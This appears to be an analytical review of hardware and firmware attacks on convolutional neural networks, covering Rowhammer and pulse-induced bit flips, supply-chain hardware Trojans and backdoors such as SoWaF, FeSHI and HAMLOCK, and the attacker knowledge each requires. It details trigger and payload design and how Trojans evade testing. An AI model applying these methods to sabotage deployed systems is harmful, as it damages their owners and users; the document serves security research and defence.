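# How much an attacker must know about a convolutional neural network to attack it through hardware or firmware

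## What an attacker can know about a network, and how hardware faults reach it

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a program that classifies images, or other data arranged on a grid, through a series of arithmetic steps. The numbers in those steps are learned from examples. A CNN runs on a processor or a specialised chip, with memory that holds the learned numbers and low-level code that carries out the arithmetic. An attacker who corrupts any of these can make the network give wrong answers without changing the images it receives or the data it learned from.

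Researchers have published many such attacks since 2018, which differ in how much the attacker must know beforehand. Some require the attacker to know every learned number in the network. Others require only its layout or a few of its layers, and some require no knowledge of the network. Keeping a network secret therefore protects it only against attacks that depend on the hidden information.

### One image through LeNet

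LeNet is a small CNN for reading handwritten digits. LeCun (1998) described the best-known version, LeNet-5, in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*. The *LeNet* chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning presents a simplified form, which turns a 28×28-pixel grayscale image into ten scores, one for each class.

The first layer is a convolution. A kernel, which is a 5×5 grid of weights, slides across the image. At each position the network multiplies the 25 weights by the 25 pixels underneath, sums the products and adds another learned number, the bias. With two pixels of padding around the edge there are 28×28 positions, so each kernel produces a 28×28 grid, called a channel. The layer has six kernels, and their six channels make up its feature map, the array of numbers that one layer passes to the next. Hardware papers tend to use the term this way, though LeCun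 used it for a single channel. A fixed function, the sigmoid, then maps every value into the range from 0 to 1.

The next layer is a pooling layer, which has no learned numbers and replaces each 2×2 block with its average, halving the height and width. The second convolution has sixteen kernels, each of which covers all six channels and so needs 6×25 = 150 weights. Another pooling layer reduces the result to sixteen 5×5 channels, which are then arranged as a single row of 400 numbers. Three fully connected layers follow, in which every output has its own weight for every input. The last one produces the ten scores, and the network's answer is the class with the highest score.

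| Layer | Shape of the feature map it passes on | Weights | Biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution | 6×28×28 | 150 | 6 |
| Pooling | 6×14×14 | 0 | 0 |
| Convolution | 16×10×10 | 2,400 | 16 |
| Pooling | 16×5×5 | 0 | 0 |
| Fully connected | 120 | 48,000 | 120 |
| Fully connected | 84 | 10,080 | 84 |
| Fully connected | 10 | 840 | 10 |

The three fully connected layers are LeNet's classification layers, although some authors use that name only for the final one. The first fully connected layer holds 78% of the network's 61,706 parameters. The two convolutional layers hold 4% but do 86% of the multiplications, because they reuse each weight at every position. Biases make up less than half a percent of the parameters.

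Knowing a network's architecture means knowing the types, sizes, order and connections of its layers. This is roughly the information in the first two columns of this table, which someone could write down without knowing any learned numbers. The connections do not always follow from the sizes. In LeCun's original network, most of the sixteen channels in the second convolution take input from only three or four of the six channels before them, in a pattern that LeCun chose by hand. An attacker who knew only the layer sizes would have to guess that pattern.

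### What one flipped bit does to a weight

After training, a network's weights are usually in 32-bit floating-point format. One bit holds the sign *s*, eight bits hold an exponent *e*, and 23 bits hold a fraction *m*, the mantissa. The weight's value is (−1)^*s* × 1.*m* × 2^(*e*−127).

*Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of 0.15625, a plausible size for a weight. It equals 1.25 × 2^−3, so the stored exponent is 124, or 01111100 in binary. Flipping the first of those eight bits changes the exponent to 252 and the weight to 1.25 × 2^125, about 5 × 10^37. Flipping a bit far down in the mantissa changes the weight by only a few millionths. Ordinary nonzero weights between −1 and 1 all have a 0 at the top of the exponent, and changing it to a 1 multiplies the weight by 2^128. The damage also spreads, because a weight in LeNet's first convolution enters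 784 sums for every image, and every kernel in the second convolution uses the results.

Quantization limits how far a single bit flip can move a weight. It stores each weight as a small integer *q* = round(*r*/*S*) + *Z*, where *r* is the real value, *S* is a scale and *Z* is the integer that represents zero. In the common 8-bit format, *q* runs from −128 to 127. Suppose the largest weight in a layer is 1, and set *S* = 1/127 and *Z* = 0. Then 0.15625 becomes 20, or 00010100. The top bit of a signed 8-bit integer counts for −128, so flipping it gives −108, which represents about −0.85. This value is badly wrong but still the size of an ordinary weight. Flipping any other bit moves the weight by at most 64 steps.

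Experiments support this. Hong and colleagues called a parameter vulnerable if flipping one of its bits could reduce the network's accuracy by more than a tenth. About half of the floating-point parameters in their digit-reading networks met that test, and low-precision formats cut the share to 1–2%. In *The Weight of a Bit*, Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026) fired a single electromagnetic pulse at a memory chip that held the weights of larger image classifiers. The pulse corrupted between 6% and 7.5% of the bits on average, whichever number format the weights used. The floating-point networks then gave nearly random answers. In one block of 32-bit weights, values that had ranged from −1.04 to 0.76 spread over almost the format's entire range. The 8-bit version of VGG-11 held up best, and its accuracy stayed at around 70%.

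But the pulse caused errors without regard to which bits mattered. Breier and colleagues also list an earlier attack in which about 13 well-chosen flips reduced a quantized network's accuracy to around zero. So quantization makes knowledge of the network more valuable, because an arbitrary flip in an integer weight usually has little effect and the attacker has to find the few that do serious damage.

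Biases are an exception, because software normally stores them in 32 bits. A layer adds up many products of 8-bit numbers, and the sum would overflow eight bits, so the hardware keeps it in 32 bits and adds the biases directly to it. The top bit of a 32-bit integer is worth about two billion steps, compared with 128 for an 8-bit integer. A step in a bias differs in size from a step in a weight, but by far too little to offset that gap. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that exploits these 32-bit biases.

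### Three routes to the hardware

An attacker's earliest opportunity comes before the device exists. A company with a trained network may hire a third-party designer to turn it into a circuit, often for an FPGA, a chip that its owner can rewire by loading a configuration file. In the usual exchange, as described in *FeSHI* (Odetola, Khalid and colleagues, 2021), the company provides the layers to build and a verification dataset of inputs and expected outputs, and the designer returns the configuration file. A dishonest designer can add a hardware Trojan, which consists of a trigger that activates under some condition and a payload that then corrupts the computation.

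This attacker works in the supply chain and does not need to come near the device again. The designer must also know the weights of any layer they build, but the owner can withhold the rest of the network. In *SoWaF*, Odetola and Hasan (2021) say that most earlier hardware attacks need the full architecture, and they consider a designer who sees neither the first layers nor the last.

The second route is fault injection, which disturbs hardware that has not been tampered with while it runs. Rowhammer is the main method for flipping a network's stored bits. Main memory (DRAM) stores each bit as electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. Repeatedly accessing one row makes charge leak faster from the rows beside it. If there are enough accesses before the memory next refreshes its charge, some bits in those neighbouring rows flip. An ordinary program can cause this by accessing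 its own memory, so the attacker does not need permission to write to the victim's data.

But an attacker can flip only bits stored in weak cells, which are sparse, so knowing the best bit to flip is not enough. The individual chip determines where the weak cells are and in which direction they flip. Memory makers have added countermeasures such as error-correcting codes and extra refreshes for the neighbours of frequently accessed rows, but Yan, Qiu and Zhang (2025) note in *ObfusBFA* that more sophisticated versions of Rowhammer bypass both.

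A Rowhammer attacker typically runs an unprivileged program on the same physical machine as the victim, such as a shared cloud server. Rakin, Luo and colleagues (2020), in *Deep-Dup*, imagine two customers renting parts of the same FPGA. One runs circuits that draw enough power to make the shared supply voltage dip, which corrupts the other's network weights as they load from memory. Rakin and colleagues acknowledge that cloud companies did not yet rent out FPGAs this way. Breier and colleagues needed physical access to place a coil one millimetre above the chip.

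On the third route, the attacker changes the code that runs the network instead of its weights. That code may be a program compiled from this particular network or a mathematics library that many networks share. According to Yan and colleagues, one flipped bit in a shared library can disrupt every network that relies on it. The attacker is again usually an unprivileged user of the same machine, and usually uses Rowhammer. On small devices the code is firmware inside the chip, and a physical pulse can interfere with it. Breier and colleagues cite experiments in which a pulse made a microcontroller skip one instruction, which changed the network's prediction.

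A fault chosen at random is unlikely to work here either. Yan and colleagues reversed the 154,554 conditional jumps in OpenBLAS, a widely used library, one at a time while the network ResNet-50 classified images. Only 85 of the reversals lowered the network's accuracy. Another 148 made the program crash or hang, and the rest had no noticeable effect. An attacker on this route needs to study the library, which is separate from studying the network.

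### What there is to know

Seven kinds of information come up again and again in these attacks.

- The architecture. It gives the size and type of every stored array, so it also reveals which arrays are the biases. Attackers can sometimes recover it through side channels.
- The weights. Together with the architecture they let the attacker run a private copy of the network and try out the damage in advance.
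- Training or test data. Without examples the attacker cannot measure accuracy, even on a private copy.
- The first layers. An attacker without them does not know what feature map a given image will produce further in.
- The classification layers. An attacker without them can see that a feature map has changed, but not whether the answer has.
- Query access, meaning the ability to submit inputs and read the answers.
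- The location of the model in memory. A list of bits to flip is no use to someone who cannot say where those bits are.

A verification dataset is not clearly training data or test data. For a designer who builds only the middle layers of a network, it consists of those layers' input and output feature maps, with no images or classes. Running it through the layers still shows which values are common there and which are rare.

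Most bit-flip attacks on quantized networks need the architecture, the weights and test data, as Abumandour and colleagues point out. The attacker needs all three for the bit search, the calculation that picks which bits to flip. At each step, the search looks for the bit whose flip most increases the loss *L*(*f*(*x*; Θ)), a measure of how wrong the network *f* is on test inputs *x* when its stored parameters are Θ. Even LeNet, with 8-bit weights, has about half a million bits, and testing every bit in a large network would take very long. The search therefore uses the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter. If a flip moves a parameter by Δ, the loss changes by roughly the slope times Δ. The architecture determines the formula for the slope, and the attacker needs the weights and data to calculate its value. If the victim trains the network a little further, the weights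 change and the chosen bits may no longer be the right ones.

This knowledge of the network gives the attacker no power over the machine. Hong and colleagues treat the two separately, distinguishing a surgical attacker, who can flip a bit at an intended place in memory, from a blind one, who has no idea where a flip will land. A surgical attacker who knows the network can tune the damage from minor to catastrophic, while a blind attacker gains practically nothing from the same knowledge, having no way to act on it. A surgical attacker who knows nothing about the network can flip any chosen bit but can only hope that it matters.

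When a paper claims that its attacker needs little knowledge, it is also worth checking how much access to the hardware the attacker has. The third-party designer in *SoWaF* and *FeSHI* cannot see either end of the network, but builds the circuit. Breier and colleagues' pulse targets no particular weight, but the attacker needs physical access to the memory chip. Neither is obviously weaker than a Rowhammer attacker who knows every weight but can flip only the bits that happen to be vulnerable in the memory chip.

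### White-box, gray-box and black-box

Papers usually reduce all this to three labels. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) has tried to standardise them for attacks on machine learning in general. It treats query access as a capability, separate from knowledge. The hardware papers use their own definitions of the labels.

| Source | White-box attacker knows | Gray-box attacker knows | Black-box attacker knows |
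|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Everything, including the training data | Something in between, such as the architecture without the weights | Little or nothing; may have query access |
| Hong and colleagues | At least part of the network | Label not used | Nothing about the architecture, the parameters or their place in memory |
| Rakin and colleagues | Architecture, weights, gradients, test data and query answers | Label not used | Sample test data and query answers |
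| Odetola and colleagues | Label not used | Some middle layers and a verification dataset | Label not used |

An attacker who knows the architecture but none of the weights would be gray-box to NIST but white-box under Hong and colleagues' definition, which requires only partial knowledge. Rakin and colleagues' black-box attacker has a sample of test data. Hong and colleagues' black-box attacker has no such sample, and NIST lists access to data like the training data among its typical gray-box assumptions. Rakin and colleagues warn that definitions vary between papers and spell out their own.

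Research outside hardware attacks also uses these labels inconsistently. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey of attacks that slow networks down, uses "grey-box" for an attacker who has the architecture but not the exact weights. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025), which concerns networks that recognise radio transmitters, has two opposite grey-box settings, one where the attacker has the model but not the data and one where the attacker has the data but not the model. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025), another survey, classifies a voltage attack as black-box even though the attacker must know which accelerator chip the victim uses, on the grounds that the attack requires no further knowledge of the model. The labels are tolerable shorthand within one paper, but they are close to useless for comparing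 papers, where a list of what the attacker has works better.

### Untargeted and targeted attacks

How much an attacker must know also depends on what the attacker wants. In an untargeted attack, the attacker tries to lower overall accuracy, ultimately to the level of random guessing, which is about 10% with ten equally common classes and 0.1% with a thousand. Rakin and colleagues express this as finding altered weights that maximise the average loss over all test inputs. For a targeted attack, they use the same formula but take inputs from only one class, so that the network stops recognising ostriches, for example.

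That formula has no term for the other classes, so the attacker gains nothing under it by leaving them alone. Abumandour and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which a targeted attack makes the network fail on specific inputs while its accuracy on the rest holds up. Breier and colleagues call an attack targeted when the attacker decides which wrong class comes out. "Targeted" can therefore refer to the choice of what gets misclassified or to the choice of wrong answer, and a paper may claim one without the other.

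An untargeted attack requires much less knowledge. A single very large number in the right layer can overwhelm the values in all later layers, and the attacker doesn't need to understand what that layer does. To cause errors in one class without affecting the others, the attacker has to know which weights inputs from that class depend on, and needs some way to check that the network still handles the other classes correctly. That normally requires examples from the class, plus either a private copy of the network or many queries to the real one. In the scheme of Hong and colleagues, only an attacker with both surgical control and knowledge of the network can force an error on a chosen input without significantly reducing overall accuracy.

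Trojans that activate on rare values inside a feature map, like those in *FeSHI*, fall between the two aims. They leave most images unaffected, as a precise attack would, but a designer who has seen neither the images nor the classes cannot predict which images will trigger them or which classes the network will then assign.

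## Hardware Trojans designed with the whole network known

In *FeSHI*, Odetola and colleagues compare seven earlier hardware Trojans and mark all of them as needing the full architecture. That assumption was natural when one designer built the whole network. But a Trojan designed with the whole network known does not necessarily depend on all of that knowledge, and its trigger and payload can require very different knowledge.

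### Choosing which neurons to alter

*Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* (Clements and Lao, 2018) considers a chip with a trained network wired permanently into its circuits. An attacker in the supply chain can read the architecture and every weight from the design, but has no training or test data. The Trojan changes the circuits that compute a few neurons, the units that each produce one value in a feature map, and leaves the weights unchanged. The attacker wants the network to classify one selected input as a chosen class.

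The attacker picks that input, *x̃*, and a layer *l* to tamper with. Running *x̃* through the earlier layers gives *H*<sub>*l*−1</sub>, the feature map that enters layer *l*. Running this through layer *l* gives *H*<sub>*l*</sub>. The attacker then looks for a small change *p* that makes the remaining layers produce the chosen class *ỹ*:

*F*<sub>*l*+1:*L*</sub>(*H*<sub>*l*</sub> + *p*) = *ỹ*

Here *F*<sub>*l*+1:*L*</sub> stands for all the layers after *l*. To find *p*, Clements and Lao adapt a method for making adversarial examples, which are images with slight alterations that fool a network. The original method alters as few pixels as possible, and theirs alters as few neurons as possible. For every neuron in the layer they calculate how each class's score would respond if the neuron's output rose. They then rank the neurons by

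*S* = β<sub>1</sub> × (fall in the current class's score) + β<sub>2</sub> × (rise in the chosen class's score) + β<sub>3</sub> × (fall in the other scores),

where the attacker sets the three β values. The attacker raises the output of the top neuron, recalculates, and repeats until the answer changes. A second ranking finds neurons whose output should fall. Some networks limit how far each neuron can move, for example to the range from −1 to 1, and a neuron that reaches its limit drops out of the search.

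This completely specifies the Trojan. The circuit adds *p* when the feature map entering layer *l* closely matches *H*<sub>*l*−1</sub>, and otherwise computes the correct values.

Clements and Lao tested this on a seven-layer CNN for MNIST (handwritten digits) and a similar network for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). Making the MNIST network assign a selected input to a specified class took Trojans in 0.39% of the 5,880 neurons in the fifth hidden layer, or about 23 neurons, and worked 99% of the time. The abstract reports that 0.03% on average, or about 2 neurons, was enough for this, but the detailed results give that figure for the untargeted version of the attack.

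Both numbers are small and depend on the setup. With an image of random pixels instead of a realistic digit, about 5 neurons were enough to force a specified class. When the network limited each neuron's range, the same task took about 89 neurons.

In every setting, the network with the Trojan gave the same prediction as the original for all the normal test images. This is expected, because a test image can expose the Trojan only if it produces nearly the same feature map as the attacker's input, and that feature map contains thousands of values. Testing more ordinary images would hardly help the owner detect it. These were software experiments. Clements and Lao sketch possible circuits but give no measurements of their size, and a trigger that compared fewer values to save space might activate more often.

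To design the trigger, the attacker uses the layers before *l*, which determine *H*<sub>*l*−1</sub>. To design the payload, the attacker uses layer *l* and the layers after it, which determine how a change affects the network's answer. The attacker therefore uses the whole network, but only because the trigger and payload are both in a middle layer. In the first layer, the pattern to recognise is the input image itself, which the attacker can determine without knowing any weights. In the output layer, the payload only has to raise the right score, so the attacker needs to know which output belongs to which class. Clements and Lao's attack worked in both of these layers. A Trojan with its trigger at the input and its payload at the output could in principle be designed without knowing any weights.

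The attack has another requirement that has nothing to do with knowledge of the network: someone has to show *x̃* to the finished device.

### A trigger that waits for rare values

Odetola, Mohammed and Hasan (2019), in *A Stealthy Hardware Trojan Exploiting the Architectural Vulnerability of Deep Learning Architectures*, object to this last requirement because a device's user may never supply the special image. Their Input Interception Attack activates on values that occur occasionally in normal use. The attacker is a third-party designer who has the network's architecture, all its parameters and a verification dataset (called a validation set in the paper).

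The verification dataset gives this attacker a small sample of ordinary images for the same task, 100 in the experiment. The paper's claim that the attacker has no information about the training or test data is therefore true only of the files themselves.

The designer runs these images through the network and records the output of the first fully connected layer. The designer then picks a range between three and four standard deviations from the average, where values are rare but possible. In LeNet, one such range was 1,833 to 1,943. If any value in the layer's output falls in this range, the Trojan replaces the next image with one stored on the chip and then resets.

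In a test with 1,000 images, the Trojan activated 20 times. Each activation can cause at most one wrong answer, so accuracy could have fallen by no more than two percentage points. Odetola and colleagues do not report the actual drop, but it would be slightly smaller in practice because the stored image will sometimes belong to the same class as the one it replaces. The attacker does not control when the errors happen. The Trojan increased the use of look-up tables, the basic logic cells of an FPGA, by about 1% for LeNet and 2% for a CIFAR-10 network, and added almost no delay.

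The trigger depends on the output of one layer for some sample inputs. To compute that output, the designer needs the weights up to that layer but nothing about later layers. The payload does not depend on the weights. It requires a stored image, which could be a verification image from the class the attacker wants the network to output, and access to the point where images enter the chip. So this attacker knew far more about the network than the attack used. But the attack did need access to incoming images, which a designer who built only the middle layers would not have.

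### Trojans built before the network exists

Companies that make general-purpose accelerators usually do not know which networks their customers will run. *Memory Trojan Attack on Neural Network Accelerators*, a 2019 conference paper by Zhao, Hu and colleagues, describes an attacker who knows even less. This attacker supplies only the memory controller, which moves data between the accelerator and main memory, and knows neither the network nor the software that maps it onto the chip.

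In *SoWaF*, Odetola and Hasan list this Memory Trojan as an attack that needs an input image as its trigger but not the full architecture. Both entries are correct, but they weaken the paper's claim that *SoWaF* was the first hardware attack on a CNN by an attacker without full knowledge of the network.

The Memory Trojan first has to find the input image, which makes up only about 1.2% of the memory traffic for AlexNet, a well-known image classifier. It relies only on that traffic and the fact that nearly all CNNs end in fully connected layers, which read many weights and write few results. LeNet's first fully connected layer, for example, reads 48,000 weights to produce 120 numbers, while its first convolution reads 150 weights to produce 4,704. The ratio of reads to writes therefore drops sharply when the network finishes one image and starts the next, so the data after the drop must include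 the new image.

*Practical Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Memory Trojaning* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020), a longer version of the work, treats a drop of more than 2,000-fold in the ratio as the sign of a new image. Between other layers, the ratio usually fell by a factor of two at most. The method worked for several families of networks on three simulated accelerators. It would presumably fail on a network that had no fully connected layer at the end or was small enough to stay in the chip's own memory.

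The trigger image is a fractal, a pattern that repeats at different scales, and the attacker designs it without any of the victim's data. The memory controller receives the image in pieces of 8×8 pixels, and the Trojan counts how many of them resemble one another. The Trojan still detected the trigger 91% of the time after heavy cropping, rotation and blurring. About 2 in 10,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs also activated it, but a second similarity check eliminated these false alarms in the tests.

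For an untargeted attack, the payload overwrites randomly chosen feature-map values with zeros. Replacing 30% of the values in the convolutional layers cut a ResNet classifier's accuracy by 95% relative to its original level. Odetola and colleagues, in their paper on the Input Interception Attack, say that the Memory Trojan requires a layer-by-layer sensitivity analysis to find the right layer to attack. Zhao and colleagues' design for the Memory Trojan includes no such analysis, and zeroing random values does not require one.

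Forcing a network to output a chosen class is harder. Hu and colleagues' Trojan blanks out part of the image and inserts a 16×16-pixel patch, calculated in advance to push networks towards that class. They designed the patches using four publicly known networks. On new images, these networks output the chosen class, out of 1,000 classes, more than 80% of the time. Four networks not used in the design did so more than 60% of the time. Without the blanking, success was below 2%.

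These are good results for an attacker who never sees the victim's network, but the test conditions somewhat favored the attacker. All four new networks were VGG or ResNet models, and the patches were made partly with other models from those two families. The networks also had the same thousand classes. An attacker who did not know what the victim's network classified could not prepare a patch this way.

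Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2024) write in *Evil from Within* that an attacker must know the model to mount a targeted backdoor attack. A backdoor makes a network misclassify any input that carries a chosen mark. They therefore put a programmable Trojan into the accelerator and leave it empty. Once the device is in use, the attacker extracts the network from it, calculates which parameters to replace, and loads the replacements into the Trojan. The attacker needs no training data. In a traffic-sign network, replacing 30 parameters (0.069% of the total) made the system read stop signs as right-of-way signs when a mark covered 6.25% of the image. The Trojan added 0.24% to the size of the accelerator's circuit.

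Hu and colleagues' patches suggest that the claim is too strong if it covers every way of forcing a chosen class. It is more convincing for attacks that change a few of the network's own parameters, which are the kind Warnecke and colleagues have in mind. Even for those attacks, the attacker can acquire the knowledge long after the chip leaves the factory.

### Splitting a backdoor between the model and the chip

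*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) again assumes an attacker with full knowledge, in this case a manufacturer who receives the architecture, the weights and a few clean images. The manufacturer alters the network to recognise a mark in an image and alters the chip to change the network's answer when the mark is present. HAMLOCK splits the backdoor this way because scanning tools can look for one that sits entirely in the weights, while one entirely in hardware would need complicated circuits to recognise the same mark in many different images.

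*Hu-Fu* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2018) had already divided an attack between hardware and software. According to Amgain and colleagues, its design reserved a large part of the network for the malicious function, such as five of the nine weights in a 3×3 kernel, and often needed a physical wire to switch that function on. Zhao and colleagues add that the attacker had to retrain the network to preserve its accuracy.

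HAMLOCK's simplest version modifies one neuron in the first layer. The mark is a 3×3-pixel square, and the attacker sets the neuron's weights to zero outside it. The neuron's response to the mark is *w*·*δ* + *b*, where *w* holds the remaining weights, *δ* the mark's pixel values and *b* the bias. The response is strongest when each pixel value has the same sign as its weight, so the attacker can choose the mark to suit the weights or change the signs of the weights to suit the mark. The attacker then adjusts the bias so that the neuron's response to clean images stays below a threshold.

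A small circuit on the chip checks the sign or exponent of this neuron's output. If the output is above the threshold, another circuit adds a large number to the exponent of the chosen class's score so that it exceeds all the other scores. The attacker does not train the network to associate the mark with that class.

Amgain and colleagues tested the attack with LeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18 on four image datasets. With the single-neuron version of the Trojan active, the networks classified every marked image as the chosen class. The same altered networks did so at most 0.6% of the time when run without the Trojan. A version that spreads the signal over three neurons in randomly chosen layers succeeded 93–97% of the time on the two larger networks and always on LeNet. Accuracy on clean images fell by at most 2.8 percentage points across all versions.

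The Trojan added no more than 0.10% to the area of any accelerator. The three-neuron version increased power use by 3.39% for VGG-16, although the abstract cites area and power overheads as low as 0.01%. The added circuit was the same for every network, but the VGG-16 accelerator used only 0.70 milliwatts without it, compared with 186.7 for ResNet-18. Amgain and colleagues got these figures from chip-design software and did not manufacture a chip. They argue that hardware tests would miss the Trojan but did not run any.

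The single-neuron version uses little of what this attacker knows, and hardly anything about the layers between the trigger neuron and the class scores. To design the trigger, the attacker needs the weights of one neuron, most of which the attacker overwrites anyway, and enough knowledge of clean images to set the threshold. To design the payload, the attacker needs to know where the chip computes the chosen class's score and roughly how large the scores get, which the attacker can learn from a few clean images.

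The three-neuron version uses more information. The attacker compares the network's internal values for 100 images with and without the mark, and silences neurons one at a time to find some that the network can work without. Silencing neurons requires the rest of the network and correctly labelled images, but its purpose is to keep accuracy high so that the owner notices nothing. In tests with VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, using only five images still gave a success rate of 70%, and using images from a single class gave more than 90%.

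Keeping the first and last layers from the manufacturer would block HAMLOCK's single-neuron version, which needs both, and would also stop the Input Interception Attack from swapping images. In 2019, Odetola and colleagues proposed a related defence, dividing the layers among unrelated designers so that none could measure how well a Trojan worked.

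## SoWaF and FeSHI: Trojans designed without the first and last layers

A company that outsources its circuit can build the first and last layers itself, so that the outside designer never sees an image or a class. In *SoWaF*, Odetola and Hasan call this practice secure and then design a Trojan that works despite it. Odetola and colleagues attack the same arrangement in *FeSHI*, which appeared later in 2021.

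In 2019, Odetola and colleagues recommended dividing a network among designers, assuming that none of them could measure a Trojan's stealth or its damage. Their 2021 papers attack this arrangement and show that a designer can measure stealth, in the sense of how rarely the Trojan activates, because the owner supplies the data for it. The designer still cannot measure the damage, because that requires the rest of the network and some labelled images, which the designer does not have.

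### What the designer of the middle layers receives

The designer has the architecture and weights of the outsourced layers, and a verification dataset of the feature maps that enter and leave them. The designer also gets every feature map in between by running the inputs through one layer at a time. The designer does not know what the network classifies or how many layers come before and after the outsourced ones.

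A network may also be divided for reasons other than security. A small device often cannot run a whole CNN, so several devices may each run a few layers, with each device passing its feature maps to the next. FeSHI covers this case too, with the layers on separate FPGAs. Odetola and colleagues call this arrangement horizontal collaboration, but Mehrafrooz, Siyadatzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *A Security Analysis of CNN Partitioning Strategies for Distributed Inference*, call it vertical partitioning and use "horizontal" for cutting every layer into slices.

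An attacker can learn more about the images from feature maps than an owner might expect. Mehrafrooz and colleagues trained a decoder, a network that turns feature maps back into images, and gave the reconstructed images to the original CNN. The CNN was more likely to put a reconstruction in the same class as the original image when the feature maps came from an early layer. *DIA diffusion based inverse network attack on collaborative inference* describes a stronger method, which improved on earlier attacks on CNNs by an average of 29% on a standard measure of similarity to the original image.

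Mehrafrooz and colleagues assumed an eavesdropper who knew neither the architecture nor the weights but could submit images to the complete system. They trained the decoder on 40,000 images paired with their feature maps. A third-party designer has no such pairs, at least until the finished product is on sale. SoWaF and FeSHI need much less, because their designer only has to find out which values are rare.

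### Choosing a rare value

SoWaF monitors the value at one randomly chosen position in one channel of a feature map. The designer runs the verification dataset through the layers, records this value for each input, and looks for a range that contains only a few of the recorded values. In the finished device, the Trojan activates whenever the value falls in that range.

FeSHI comes in three versions. The layer-wise version compares every value in a feature map with the chosen range, the channel-wise version compares one channel, and the index-wise version compares one position, as SoWaF does. To find the range, the designer pools all the values that the layer produces for the verification dataset, calculates their mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, and chooses a range outside *μ* ± 3*σ*. For LeNet's first convolution, these limits were about −441 and 450, calculated from 100 images. A dynamic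 variant stores five ranges on the chip and uses a value in the incoming data to select one, which makes it harder for a tester to find inputs that activate the Trojan.

A small dataset is enough to estimate the limits. Odetola and colleagues randomly divided 1,000 test images into subsets of 500, 200 or 100 and compared the limits from each subset with those from the full set. They differed by at most 4.5% for LeNet and 3.6% for LeNet-3D, a version for the colour photographs in CIFAR-10. The 4.5% error came from the subsets of 500, while the subsets of 200 stayed within 1.4%. Larger samples should give closer estimates, and the paper doesn't explain why they didn't here. The general finding is still plausible, because every image contributes thousands of values.

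That advantage disappears when the Trojan monitors only one position, because each image then contributes one value. If 3 of 100 values fall in the chosen range, the true rate could be from about 0.6% to 8.5%.

The layer-wise version shows how rare the values have to be. In tests on five sets of 200 images, it activated between 10 and 20 times per set when placed in LeNet's first convolution. The middle of that span is 15 activations, or 7.5% of images. The layer's feature map has 6 × 24 × 24 = 3,456 values (this LeNet does not pad its images). If each value has the same independent chance *p* of falling in the range, then

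1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>3456</sup> = 0.075,

which gives *p* ≈ 0.0000226, or about 0.002% per value.

In a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, 0.27% of values lie more than three standard deviations from the mean. An average image would contain about nine such values, so a Trojan that responded to all of them would activate on nearly every image. The designer therefore has to choose a narrow range within the tail that holds about 1/120 as many values, and 100 verification images would contain only about eight values in that range.

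Assuming independence is convenient but unrealistic. Neighbouring positions in the feature map share 20 of their 25 pixels, so extreme values tend to cluster, and the true *p* is probably higher. FeSHI's other results fit the assumption badly. With *p* at 0.002%, the channel-wise version should activate between two and three times in 200 images, and the index-wise version about once in 44,000 images. The measured counts per 200 images were 4 to 15 for the channel-wise version and 0 to 5 for the index-wise version. Each version may have used its own range. The values also probably follow very different distributions at different positions, since the corners of a handwritten digit's image are almost always black.

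### A Trojan that has to pass its own test

These trigger rates could expose the Trojan during testing. The owner will presumably run the verification dataset on the finished circuit, and an active Trojan produces the wrong feature maps. If the Trojan activates on 5% of images, the chance that 100 verification inputs all pass is below 1%. At SoWaF's lower rates of 2.5% to 4.5%, the chance is between 1% and 8%. FeSHI's dynamic variant does not help the attacker, because the same input selects the same range every time.

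A careful designer would choose a range that contains no value from the dataset. The Trojan would then pass the test, but the designer would no longer know how often it activates, because a small dataset gives only a rough upper limit on the rate. Seeing no activations in 100 images, for example, is compatible with any rate from zero to about 3%.

With a reliable formula for the tail of the distribution, the designer could solve this problem by calculating how common the unseen values are. Odetola and colleagues believe they have one. They argue that feature maps follow a Gaussian distribution because the weights and inputs do, and because convolving two Gaussians gives another "according to Cramer's theorem".

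Every step of this argument is wrong. The claim about the weights relies on a common way of setting their starting values, which training then changes. The pixels of a handwritten digit are mostly black or white, so their values are far from Gaussian. Cramér's theorem is that if the sum of two independent random variables is Gaussian, then both variables must be Gaussian. It does not apply to products, and multiplying two independent Gaussian variables gives a distribution with a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian.

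Apart from the bias, every value in a convolution's feature map is a weighted sum Σ *w<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>*, with 25 terms in LeNet's first convolution and 150 in its second. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent terms is approximately Gaussian, whatever the distribution of each term, as long as a few terms don't dominate. Some versions of the theorem also allow weakly dependent terms. This is a reason to expect the values at one position in one channel, taken across many images, to form a roughly bell-shaped histogram.

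It supports little more than that. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so 25 pixels count as fewer than 25 independent terms. Pooling all positions and channels mixes bell curves with different centres and widths, and the mixture is generally not Gaussian. Many networks also apply a function called ReLU after each convolution. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, which turns the lower part of the curve into a spike.

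The Gaussian approximation is also least accurate for rare events, which are the ones the attacker needs. The Berry–Esseen theorem limits how far the true distribution can be from the Gaussian one, but for 150 independent terms that limit is at best about four percentage points, which is too loose to be useful for an event with a probability of 0.002%.

The Trojan does not depend on the failed proof, because a designer can count the values in the verification data. SoWaF's design does this without assuming any particular distribution, and FeSHI's also ends by testing the chosen range on the dataset. Without the proof, however, the attacker cannot predict beyond that data. The information leaks because the owner supplies realistic feature maps, so Odetola and colleagues suggest supplying unrelated ones instead.

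### Damage that the designer cannot measure

When SoWaF activates in a convolutional layer, its payload makes the circuit use the layer's kernels in the wrong order, so that each kernel takes the place of one from the other half of the list. A pooling layer has no kernels, so the payload reorders its output channels instead. In both cases, the next layer multiplies each channel by weights learned for a different one. The stored weights don't change, so comparing them with the owner's copy would not reveal the attack. In a small demonstration with three channels, the shuffling changed 72% of the output values by more than 95%.

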